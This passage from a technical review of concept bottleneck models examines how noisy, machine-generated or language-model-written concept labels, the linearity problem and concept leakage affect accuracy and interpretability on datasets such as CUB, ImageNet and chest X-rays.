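A CBM can legitimately exceed 37.5%, so the figure is not an upper limit. The concept predictor may detect a wing bar that the worker overlooked. It can also give a graded score that separates pale yellow from bright yellow, where the worker had to choose yes or no. The standard split has 4,796 training photographs, or 24 per species, and a classifier trained on more might learn to compensate for more of the noise. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the middle of a range with no exact limits. An accuracy above 70% is far enough outside that range to raise the question of where the rest comes from, which their audit then tests.

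### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from labeling errors by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. They then trained a CBM with the same backbone and linear label predictor as Koh and colleagues. The table gives percentages.

| Labels flipped | CUB, concepts correct | CUB, species correct | CUB, species correct after fixing every concept | AwA2, animals correct |
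|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 86.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered concept accuracy on CUB by five points and species accuracy by 24. Flipping just 10% lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. At 40%, correcting all 112 concepts at test time would still give worse results than using a model trained on clean labels without any corrections, because the label predictor had also learned the wrong weights.

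The average concept accuracy doesn't show that errors are concentrated in some concepts. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% for about a quarter of the concepts and 99.0% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all in the less accurate group.

Park and colleagues suspect that label errors harm rare concepts most, and arithmetic supports this. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked beak and 20% of the labels flip, 40 of the 50 keep the label "present" and 190 of the other 950 gain it. Only 40 of the 230 "present" labels, or 17%, are then correct. For a concept present in half the photographs, 80% would be correct.

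They also tried a training method that favors weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. The gain was larger with clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so on birds the method seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for bad labels. On AwA2, though, the gain grew with the label noise.

These figures don't measure how much CUB's own annotation errors lower accuracy, because real errors aren't random flips and tend to cluster on hidden or ambiguous parts. In a more direct comparison from the audit, the same jointly trained CBM identified the correct species 72.6% of the time when it learned from species-level labels and 58.2% when it learned from the workers' labels.

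Wrong class labels do much less harm than wrong concept labels. When Park and colleagues flipped both kinds of label, accuracy was almost the same as when they flipped only the concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* shows that concepts can even protect a model from wrong class labels. Its models check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, and the concepts are whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks is valid. With 30% of the training boards mislabelled as valid or invalid, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a CBM lost about five. A CBM whose developers had written in the rule that all 27 must be valid lost no accuracy.

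### Which datasets researchers use

*Measuring What Matters* also surveys the datasets used in 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. These are the ten most common datasets; a paper may use several.

| Dataset | Task | Papers | Examples | Concepts | Noisy labels | Subjective concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | bird species | 72 | 11,788 | 312 | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | animal species | 22 | 37,322 | 85 | yes | no |
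| CelebA | facial attributes | 21 | 202,599 | 40 | yes | yes |
| SkinCon | skin lesions | 15 | 3,230 | 48 | no | no |
| Derm7pt | melanoma | 10 | 2,045 | 7 | no | no |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 7 | 224,316 | 14 | yes | yes |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | knee X-rays | 6 | 36,369 | 10 | not available | no |
| PH2 | melanoma | 4 | 200 | 7 | no | no |
| CEBaB | restaurant reviews | 4 | 15,089 | 4 | yes | yes |
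| DTD | textures | 4 | 5,640 | 47 | no | yes |

The three most popular datasets all have noisy labels, and the survey lists their practical use as unclear. The five medical datasets have an obvious use, supporting doctors' decisions, but each appears in at most 15 papers. The "no" for SkinCon's noise is generous, because dermatologists who independently labelled its images did not fully agree with the original labels.

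### Robots with known concepts

For real pictures, nobody knows the complete list of concepts that determines the label. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using drawings of fictional robots, with a rule chosen by the researchers that determines whether each robot is a Glorp or a Drent. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointed or flat. An annotator who doesn't know this might record the feet as square or L-shaped instead.

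With seven concepts that matched the rule, a CBM classified 84.5% of robots correctly. Replacing the concept "pointed or flat" with six foot shapes, for twelve concepts in total, lowered accuracy to 77.6%. Every label was correct in both cases, so the loss came from the choice of concepts. Some test robots had foot shapes absent from training and therefore from the list. A model given every feature would have scored 99%.

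The benchmark also varies who corrects the concepts at test time. With at most one correction per robot, accuracy with the seven concepts rose to 88.6% when a simulated expert with 80% accuracy supplied the answers, but fell to 83.9% when a language model did. Nearly all of the difference came from one concept, whether the robot has knees, on which the language model was right only half the time. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the accuracies swapped too. When the expert answered for every concept, accuracy was lower than with at most one correction, at 86.0%, because one answer in five was wrong.

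### Fewer human labels

The cheapest human labels are those for whole classes. Koh and colleagues' table for CUB has only 22,400 entries (200 species × 112 concepts), which an ornithologist could fill in from a field guide without looking at the photographs. Like the voted labels, though, such a table would have the flaw of describing the species rather than the individual bird.

Annotators can also label only some images for each concept. Daneshjou and colleagues trained each of their 22 concept detectors on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. That took 2,200 labels, or 1.4% of the number of judgements made on the 3,230 images. The actual reduction in work is smaller, because someone first has to find the 50 images with the concept. If a concept appears in 2% of images, they would have to look through about 2,500.

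They attached these detectors to an existing skin cancer network and trained a linear layer on top. The concept model scored 0.639 at telling malignant from benign lesions and the original network scored 0.595, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores are poor. The concept model's last layer was also trained on 2,787 extra images, so its lead may not be due to the concepts.

If some concept labels are missing, the training algorithm can skip them when it adds up the concept errors. This is harmless if the labels are missing at random. The robot benchmark includes a case in which labels are missing three times as often when the concept is present. Suppose 60% of the "present" labels and 20% of the "absent" ones are missing. A concept that is present in half the pictures is then marked present in only a third of the remaining labels, and the model learns to under-predict it. *Semi-supervised*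 training fills in missing labels with a model's predictions, and can pass on that model's mistakes in the same way.

### Machines as annotators

Vision-language models can label concepts without a human annotator. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from three such models with existing ones. CLIP places images and text in one feature space and scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "yellow wing". Grounding DINO draws a box around the part of the picture that it matches to the phrase. LLaVA-Phi3, a small chatbot that accepts images, answers a yes-or-no question about each concept.

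The methods also differ in how much computation they need. CLIP processes each image and each phrase once and then only compares lists of numbers. Asking a chatbot about 112 concepts in each of CUB's 4,800 training images takes 537,600 questions.

The table shows precision (how often the machine's labels are right) and recall (how many of the dataset's labels the machine reproduces), averaged over concepts. CelebA has 39 concepts here. Shapes3D is a set of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as the shape and colour of an object.

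| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The results on Shapes3D are the worst, even though its colours and shapes are easy to name. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial scenes look too different from the pictures the models were trained on. No annotator was reliable on CelebA's faces.

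Grounding DINO's result on CUB looks excellent, perhaps too good. The 112 concepts come from Koh and colleagues, whose labels describe species, and crowd workers who looked at the photographs matched those labels on only 82% of pairs. Precision and agreement are different measures, but it is hard to see how a detector could match species-level labels so closely from visible evidence alone.

The errors carry over into the models trained on these labels. On CUB, Debole and colleagues measured how well each model's concept scores separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. A CBM trained on human labels got 0.91, one trained with Grounding DINO 0.79, one trained with LLaVA 0.43, and two based on CLIP 0.25 each. Guessing would normally score 0.5, so the values below that are hard to take literally, and the ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers. One of the CLIP-based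 models still predicted species almost as well as the CBM trained on human labels.

All three annotators are small by 2026 standards. Larger models might label better, as Debole and colleagues acknowledge, but would cost more to run.

Poor labels matter most when a user tries to correct the model. On Derm7pt, *Measuring What Matters* compares a CBM trained on clinicians' labels with one trained on CLIP's. Before any corrections, their accuracy is 69.0% and 69.7%. Correcting every concept raises the first to 83.8% but lowers the second to 68.8%. With only a few corrections, the second falls as low as 60.0%. Poor labels may not be the only cause. In the robot experiments, replacing a machine-labelled CBM's graded scores with fixed "present" or "absent" values that matched its own predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on the affected robots. Using the true values lowered it by 14.7 points.

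## Can concepts written by language models replace human labels?

Most image datasets have no concept labels. Since 2022, researchers have built CBMs for these datasets by taking concepts from a language model or a database of everyday facts and using a vision-language model to score each image against each concept. Some of these models come within a few points of the accuracy of an unconstrained model with the same backbone, even on ImageNet. Later experiments reached high accuracy with nonsense in place of the concepts, so it is unclear how much the concepts contribute.

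### Three ways to build the bottleneck

Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and LaBo all keep the backbone frozen and use a final linear layer to map concept scores to classes. They differ in where the concept phrases come from and how they score each image on those concepts.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent each concept as a direction in the backbone's feature space. If the backbone is CLIP, its text encoder supplies the direction for a word such as "stripes". The phrases come from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Other backbones have no text encoder, so the direction comes from a linear classifier trained on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without, as many as Daneshjou and colleagues used for each skin concept. These pictures can come from another dataset, which spares the training images for the task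 from labelling. The score of concept *i* for picture *x* is

⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²,

where f(x) holds the picture's features and cᵢ is the concept's direction. The score is high when the features point the same way as the concept. The last layer is sparse, meaning that a penalty sets most of its weights to zero. An optional second layer, trained directly on the features, corrects the remaining errors. It is a side channel.

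Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, prompt the language model GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, too close to each other or poorly matched to the training pictures. CLIP scores every training picture against every remaining phrase. The algorithm then learns a matrix W_c to turn the backbone's features into concept scores that follow CLIP's as closely as possible, and drops any concept that matches poorly. Finally, it fits a sparse layer with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The method uses CLIP only during training, so it works with any backbone.

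*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, in which GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases that leave out the class name. A selection algorithm keeps up to 50 phrases per class, favouring phrases that match few classes and sets of phrases that cover different aspects of a class. The concept score is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the phrase, so only the last layer needs training. Before training, this layer gives each class higher weights for the phrases GPT-3 wrote about it.

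### Accuracy on the same backbone

The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points, computed before rounding. The unconstrained model is a linear probe or the backbone's own classifier. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

| Model | Backbone | Dataset | Concepts | Unconstrained | Concept model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled examples | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 18.1 |
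| Post-hoc CBM, ConceptNet phrases | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 527 | 70.1 | 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled examples | ResNet-18 | CUB | 112 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 2.4 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 65.1 | 5.0 |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-18 | CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 2.4 |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 4.9 |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
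| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 1.4 |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CUB | 10,000 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 2.6 |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 50,000 | 83.9 | 84.0 | −0.1 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, their side channel raises accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%, nearly closing the gap, but the concepts then no longer account for the prediction.

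Oikarinen and colleagues report that their bird classifier beats Post-hoc CBM by about 15 points without using any concept labels. Almost all of that lead comes from the two teams' unconstrained networks, which also differ by 15 points even though both teams describe the same pretrained ResNet-18. Each method loses 2.4 points relative to its own unconstrained network.

On ImageNet, Oikarinen and colleagues also fitted a sparse layer directly to the backbone's features and reached 74.4% accuracy. Sparsity therefore accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 points that Label-free CBM loses, and the concepts account for the other 2.4. In return, a developer can read and edit the last layer. The team changed ten weights by hand after looking at individual mistakes, such as a grasshopper classified as a cricket. Across the 50,000 validation images, the edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones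 wrong.

LaBo's phrases help most when labelled pictures are scarce. With one picture per class, LaBo averages 63.4% over 11 datasets, against 51.7% for a linear probe. With four pictures per class the two are level, and with all the data the probe leads, 87.4% to 85.7%. The near-zero gap on ImageNet is LaBo's best of the 11 full-data results, but the team measured it on the same images they used to choose settings for both LaBo and the probe.

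These methods depend on CLIP, which is weak on specialised material. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend human concept labels for medical images if they exist. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converts a frozen classifier into a CBM without CLIP or concept labels. It tests the method on more than 40 classifiers and reports higher accuracy than supervised CLIP-based CBMs.

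### Why the names may not matter

Results in the original papers suggest that accuracy depends little on the phrases. On ImageNet with full training data, LaBo scores 83.97% with phrases from the largest GPT-3, 83.96% with phrases from a version about one sixty-fifth the size, and 84.07% with phrases from Wikipedia. Choosing phrases at random from the candidates lowers LaBo's accuracy by only 0.65 points on average over the 11 datasets. Switching off most of Label-free CBM's filters one at a time also changes its ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

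The explanation is a piece of linear algebra that Tapli and colleagues call the *linearity problem*. Let f(x) be a list of *d* features. The concept scores are W_c f(x), where W_c has one row per concept. The last layer multiplies the scores by its own weights W_F, so the class scores are

W_F (W_c f(x)) = (W_F W_c) f(x) = W f(x).

Two linear maps in a row make one linear map. The whole model is a linear probe, written as a product of two matrices.

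Suppose there are two features, f₁ and f₂, and a probe scores a species as 3f₁ − f₂. Now add two concepts called "magistrate", with the score f₁ + f₂, and "jurisprudence", with the score f₁ − f₂. If the last layer gives "magistrate" a weight of 1 and "jurisprudence" a weight of 2, the species scores

(f₁ + f₂) + 2(f₁ − f₂) = 3f₁ − f₂,

exactly as before. The same trick works for any probe as long as *d* of the concept directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Nothing in the calculation refers to what the concepts are called. Label-free CBM has 4,505 concepts on ImageNet for a backbone with 2,048 features, and LaBo has 50,000 for 768, so both have plenty. The equivalence is exact only if the last layer can take any weights. Sparsity limits this, and so does LaBo's rule that weights must be positive.

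With fewer concepts than features, the bottleneck does discard information. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much for *k* concepts whose directions are random numbers. If a probe has weights *w*, the expected squared error of the best imitation built on the random scores is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With half as many random concepts as features, the bound is half its maximum. With as many concepts as features, the imitation is perfect.

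Real features may need even fewer concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that *m* random concepts are enough to reconstruct the features exactly if the features occupy only an *m*-dimensional subspace. This still holds if the scores pass through a reversible function such as tanh, provided the classifier that follows is flexible enough to undo it.

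They argue that one should therefore test the concept scores themselves, and they identify two ways the scores can go wrong. A direction learned from another dataset, as in Post-hoc CBM, may not fit the task's images. Labels from a vision-language model may also contain systematic errors, for instance if the model always reports "sky" and "clouds" together. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out in training, systematic errors become part of the concept.

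### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested the linearity problem on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and separately with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Linear CBMs still exceeded 85% accuracy with either list.

They then put a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between two linear layers in the concept predictor, so the layers no longer reduce to a single matrix. The choice of concepts now matters, and accuracy fell by roughly 25 points when irrelevant concepts replaced relevant ones. Even with irrelevant concepts, the model still classifies about 60% of the pictures correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. As with the bird classifier that used car prototypes, even meaningless scores carry information about the picture.

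The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. With GPT-3's phrases, the linear CBM scores 88.0% and the non-linear one 82.3%, against 91.3% for a linear probe. Training the last layer to imitate the probe recovers about three points. The gap for linear CBMs thus seems to be small partly because they don't have much of a bottleneck.

To find out whether a list suits a dataset before training anything, Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy measure. For each picture, they take the 100 highest concept scores from a vision-language model, convert them into proportions pⱼ that add up to 1, and compute

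H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, log 100 = 4.61, if all 100 score the same. With the vision-language model SAIL, H on ImageNet100 averages 3.66 for the relevant list, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, which most of these CBMs use, the relevant list and Roman law are nearly tied at 4.48. On CUB, Roman law gets a better (lower) H with CLIP than the human-written bird attributes do, 4.42 compared with 4.46. The measure therefore depends heavily on which model supplies the scores.

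Human judgements also suggest that CLIP often gives high scores to pictures that don't fit the phrase. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten pictures that CLIP ranked highest for a LaBo concept and asked them to select those that fit it. On average across the 11 datasets, the workers selected only 14% of the pictures. Some phrases described things a picture can't show, such as "named after the city of barberton" for a daisy.

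### Five concepts per class

If concept names become irrelevant when a model can use unlimited concepts, one remedy is to limit how many it uses. Srivastava and colleagues define the *number of effective concepts* (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class in the last layer. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to check.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also checks concepts against regions of the image. GPT-3 generates concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO searches the training pictures of that class for them. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with high enough confidence, and the method discards concepts that never get a box. The concept layer then learns to predict these labels, partly from crops of the boxed regions.

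The next table shows accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. The random layer has untrained concept directions. The unconstrained results for the ordinary ResNets come from Oikarinen and colleagues. Those for CLIP come from linear probes in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM | Unconstrained |
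|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 24.3 | 59.7 | 72.6 |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 42.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | – | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | – | 75.8 | 76.7 |

On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, VLG-CBM is within 3.0 points of the unconstrained network, while Label-free CBM trails it by 15.8. With CLIP as the backbone, even VLG-CBM trails by about 13 points. Its advantage is also largest at small concept budgets. Averaged over six budgets from 5 to 30 concepts per class, it leads Label-free CBM on ImageNet by only half a point with CLIP (62.7% against 62.2%) and by six points with the ordinary ResNet-50. The random layer rises to 39.6% and 62.0%.

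Limiting a model to five concepts does not always expose meaningless ones. On CUB with ResNet-18, the random layer beats Label-free CBM by 15 points and comes within seven points of VLG-CBM. That backbone had already been trained to classify birds, so even random mixtures of its features probably separate the species well.

The total number of concepts affects accuracy less than the number each class may use. LaBo averages 79.0% accuracy over its 11 datasets with one concept per class, 83.8% with five and 85.7% with 50. But its last layer connects every class to every concept, so with "one per class" on ImageNet, each decision still uses 1,000 concept scores. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed the prediction for 81% of pictures with LaBo, 49% with Label-free CBM and 0.1% with VLG-CBM, which they had trained with that limit. If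 a user sees only the top five concepts of an unrestricted model, those concepts alone would therefore often have led to a different prediction.

One weakness of VLG-CBM is that its labels encode the class as well as what the picture shows. The detector searches each picture only for concepts on the list GPT-3 generated for that picture's class, so a bird with a black beak gets the label "black beak" only if that concept is on the list for its species. If a concept is on only one class's list, the concept layer can predict it well by learning to recognise the class.

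### Sharing concepts across classes

Lists written class by class also repeat concepts. In Zhao and colleagues' PS-CBM, GPT-4o writes concepts for each class from its name and a few example pictures. CLIP then scores every concept on all the training pictures, and the algorithm merges concepts with nearly identical scores (cosine similarity above a threshold of at least 0.9996). A merged concept belongs to every class that had one of the originals, so deer and horses share "hooves". The algorithm also limits the number of concepts per class.

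The table compares methods on 11 datasets with CLIP ResNet-50 as the backbone. The averages are computed from the individual results and differ from Zhao and colleagues' own summary by up to 2.3 points.

| Model | Average accuracy | ImageNet | CUB | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 76.3 | 72.6 | 67.4 | – |
| PS-CBM | 78.4 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 545 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 732 |
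| LaBo | 75.1 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 7,900 |
| Label-free CBM | 72.2 | 67.5 | 58.6 | 718 |

PS-CBM beats the linear probe on all 11 datasets, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. If its concept layer is linear, as in Srivastava and colleagues' analysis, the probe could represent the same classifier. In that case, the lead must come from how the two were trained, perhaps from the extra concept labels or a better-tuned penalty, and is not evidence that bottlenecks make better use of the features.

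Zhao and colleagues also propose a score that rewards small concept lists. With *l* classes, at least k = ⌈log₂ l⌉ yes-or-no concepts are necessary to tell them apart, which is 8 for the 200 birds. A model with *m* concepts gets

accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25.

The penalty for adding concepts is mild, since going from 500 to 1,000 on CUB lowers the score by less than 3%. The published scores imply that PS-CBM uses about 2,400 concepts on ImageNet. That is a twentieth of LaBo's list but more than the 1,024 numbers in this backbone's embedding, so only the sparse last layer prevents the linearity problem on ImageNet.

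PS-CBM's labels depend on the class in the same way as VLG-CBM's. Accuracy rises sharply when each class is allowed to keep one concept of its own instead of none, and levels off after two. A concept that belongs to one class can only be labeled "present" in pictures of that class, so it may be acting as a class detector with a descriptive name.

*AnyBottle* (2026) lets the number of concepts vary with the picture, so easy pictures need only a few. It adds concepts one at a time, choosing each to fix the current mistakes, and trains the model to predict from however many of them are used, in that order. Its accuracy stays close to that of its unconstrained reference on six image and two text datasets.

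### Medical concepts when the hospital changes

A bottleneck might be worth losing some accuracy if it stops a model from relying on the wrong cues. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a model called KnoBo on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

GPT-4 turns passages from medical articles in PubMed into 150 questions, each about one concept, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The training data for answering them on X-rays are 377,110 images with clinical reports. For each concept, a language model marks whether each report implies it, and a small classifier on frozen features learns to predict the mark. A linear layer then combines the 150 probabilities into a diagnosis. During training, a penalty pushes each weight towards the sign that a language model rates as medically plausible.

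Yang and colleagues built ten two-class datasets in which the diagnosis correlates with an irrelevant feature. In one, all the sick patients in the training data come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, and the test data reverse this. The others use sex, age, race, skin colour, the patient's position or the site of the lesion. Guessing scores 50%, and a model that relies entirely on the irrelevant feature scores close to zero. The team also used ten datasets without such a correlation. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

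| Model | X-rays, same link | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, same link | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/14 | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| ViT-L/14 trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
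| Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

After the reversal, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned network by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin. On the ordinary datasets, it scores 0.7 points below the linear probe on X-rays and 6.2 points below the fine-tuned network on skin, where it makes 39% more mistakes. Post-hoc CBM uses KnoBo's concept list but does no better than the linear probe after the reversal, presumably because its side channel lets it use the irrelevant cue.

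The third row of the table shows what the concept data achieve without a bottleneck, a comparison that Koh and colleagues left out of their TravelingBirds experiment. On X-rays, the concept data account for most of the improvement over the linear probe, and the bottleneck adds 3.7 points. On skin images, the bottleneck adds 11.4 points. KnoBo is not fully robust either. After the reversal, it scores 38.8% when the X-ray link involves age and 52.3%, little better than guessing, when the link involves the source of the X-rays.

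The medical literature contributes little to the overall score, which averages the linked and ordinary tests. If GPT-4 writes the questions without reading any documents, the score falls from 73.7% to 72.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 77.7% on skin. Replacing the concept detectors with CLIP's similarity scores lowers it further, to 69.9% on X-rays and 73.4% on skin. The X-ray detectors learned from reports that clinicians had written, so they still relied partly on human descriptions of the images. The skin photographs had no such reports, so GPT-4V captioned 56,590 of them. Yang and colleagues attribute KnoBo's weaker results on ordinary skin images to the lack of a large training set for the concepts.

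## How much of the accuracy comes from concept leakage?

A concept bottleneck should limit the label predictor to the information in the named concepts. Soft scores weaken that limit, because a number between 0 and 1 can hold much more information than a yes or a no. *Concept leakage* is the information about the label that the scores contain beyond the true values of the concepts. It tends to raise accuracy, so a small accuracy gap may only mean that a model leaks a lot.

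### Telling species C from species D

In the four-species example, hard scores can't separate C from D because both have a yellow belly and no striped crown. Suppose the concept predictor gives every photograph of C a score of 0.9 for yellow belly and every photograph of D a score of 0.7. Both scores are correct, since both round to "present". But the label predictor can learn to score species C as 20 × (belly score − 0.8) and species D as 0. A photograph of C gets 2 points for C, which softmax turns into a probability of 88%. A photograph of D gets −2 points for C, or 12%. The model now classifies all four species correctly.

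The difference is harmless if C has the brighter belly, because the score then describes the belly in more detail than the annotators did. But the network may instead have recognised C by its head and given it a higher belly score for that reason. The user sees 0.9 and 0.7 in both cases and can't tell from the scores which one occurred.

### Irrelevant concepts that predict the label

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave an error (RMSE) of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten, so a single concept score carried most of the information that the full model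 used.

They blamed joint training and found that the sequential models performed much like the true concepts. But in their own results, the sequential models beat the true value for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other, which suggests a small leak there too.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that leakage doesn't need joint training. They took pictures of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were false for every remaining picture. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values are useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

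The scores varied from picture to picture, although the concepts did not. The scores correlated with the main direction in which the digits differ (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues argue that any soft score varies this way, because it depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent".

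They also tested an incomplete list of concepts. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of the three. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. A jointly trained CBM scored 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept at about 0.75. Adding an unnamed number to the bottleneck did not move the leakage out of the named concepts' scores, and that number tracked the missing concept in only some runs.

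### Measuring the leak in bits

Two common measures of leakage compare a model's concept scores with the true concept values. Both use *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. *Concept-task leakage* is the information a concept's score provides about the label minus the information the concept's true value provides about the label. *Interconcept leakage* is the same difference with another concept in place of the label.

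Suppose the yellow-belly score is always 0.9 for species A and C, 0.7 for D, and 0.1 for B. The true value of "yellow belly" carries 0.81 bits of information about the species, and the score carries 1.50 bits, so the concept-task leakage is 0.69 bits. The true value carries 0.31 bits about whether the crown is striped, and the score carries 0.50 bits, so the interconcept leakage is 0.19 bits.

A model can score low on both leakage measures without using its concepts, because the measures cover only the concept scores. *Measuring What Matters* reports both measures, from one training run on the robot task, for an energy-based CBM, which predicts the label from the image until a user corrects something. This model scored 0.002 for concept-task leakage and 0.000 for interconcept leakage, compared with 0.052 and 0.012 for a plain CBM.

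### Hard scores and a penalty on extra information

The obvious remedy is to round the scores before the label predictor receives them. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2022, along with an autoregressive version that predicts the concepts in sequence, so each can depend on the earlier ones. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tested the autoregressive version and proposed an alternative that removes leaked information from the soft scores themselves.

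They point out that ordinary CBM training rewards each score for containing its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else, so a score could in principle encode the whole picture. Their *minimal CBM* adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the score (before conversion to a probability) towards 3 in every photograph that shows the concept and towards −3 in every other. This penalises any difference in score between two photographs with the same concept value. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which hides small differences such as the one between species C and D.

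Almudévar and colleagues compared the designs on tasks where they had deliberately left relevant properties off the concept list. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of scenes, with every property of each picture known. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. The table gives label accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Unconstrained network | CBM, soft scores | Autoregressive CBM, hard scores | Minimal CBM, strongest penalty |
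|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

On the two artificial datasets, the plain CBM looks as accurate as the unconstrained network, but both remedies lower its accuracy to nearly the same low figure. About 70 to 75 points of its accuracy therefore came from leakage. On the real photographs, the remedies lower accuracy by between 1 and 5 points.

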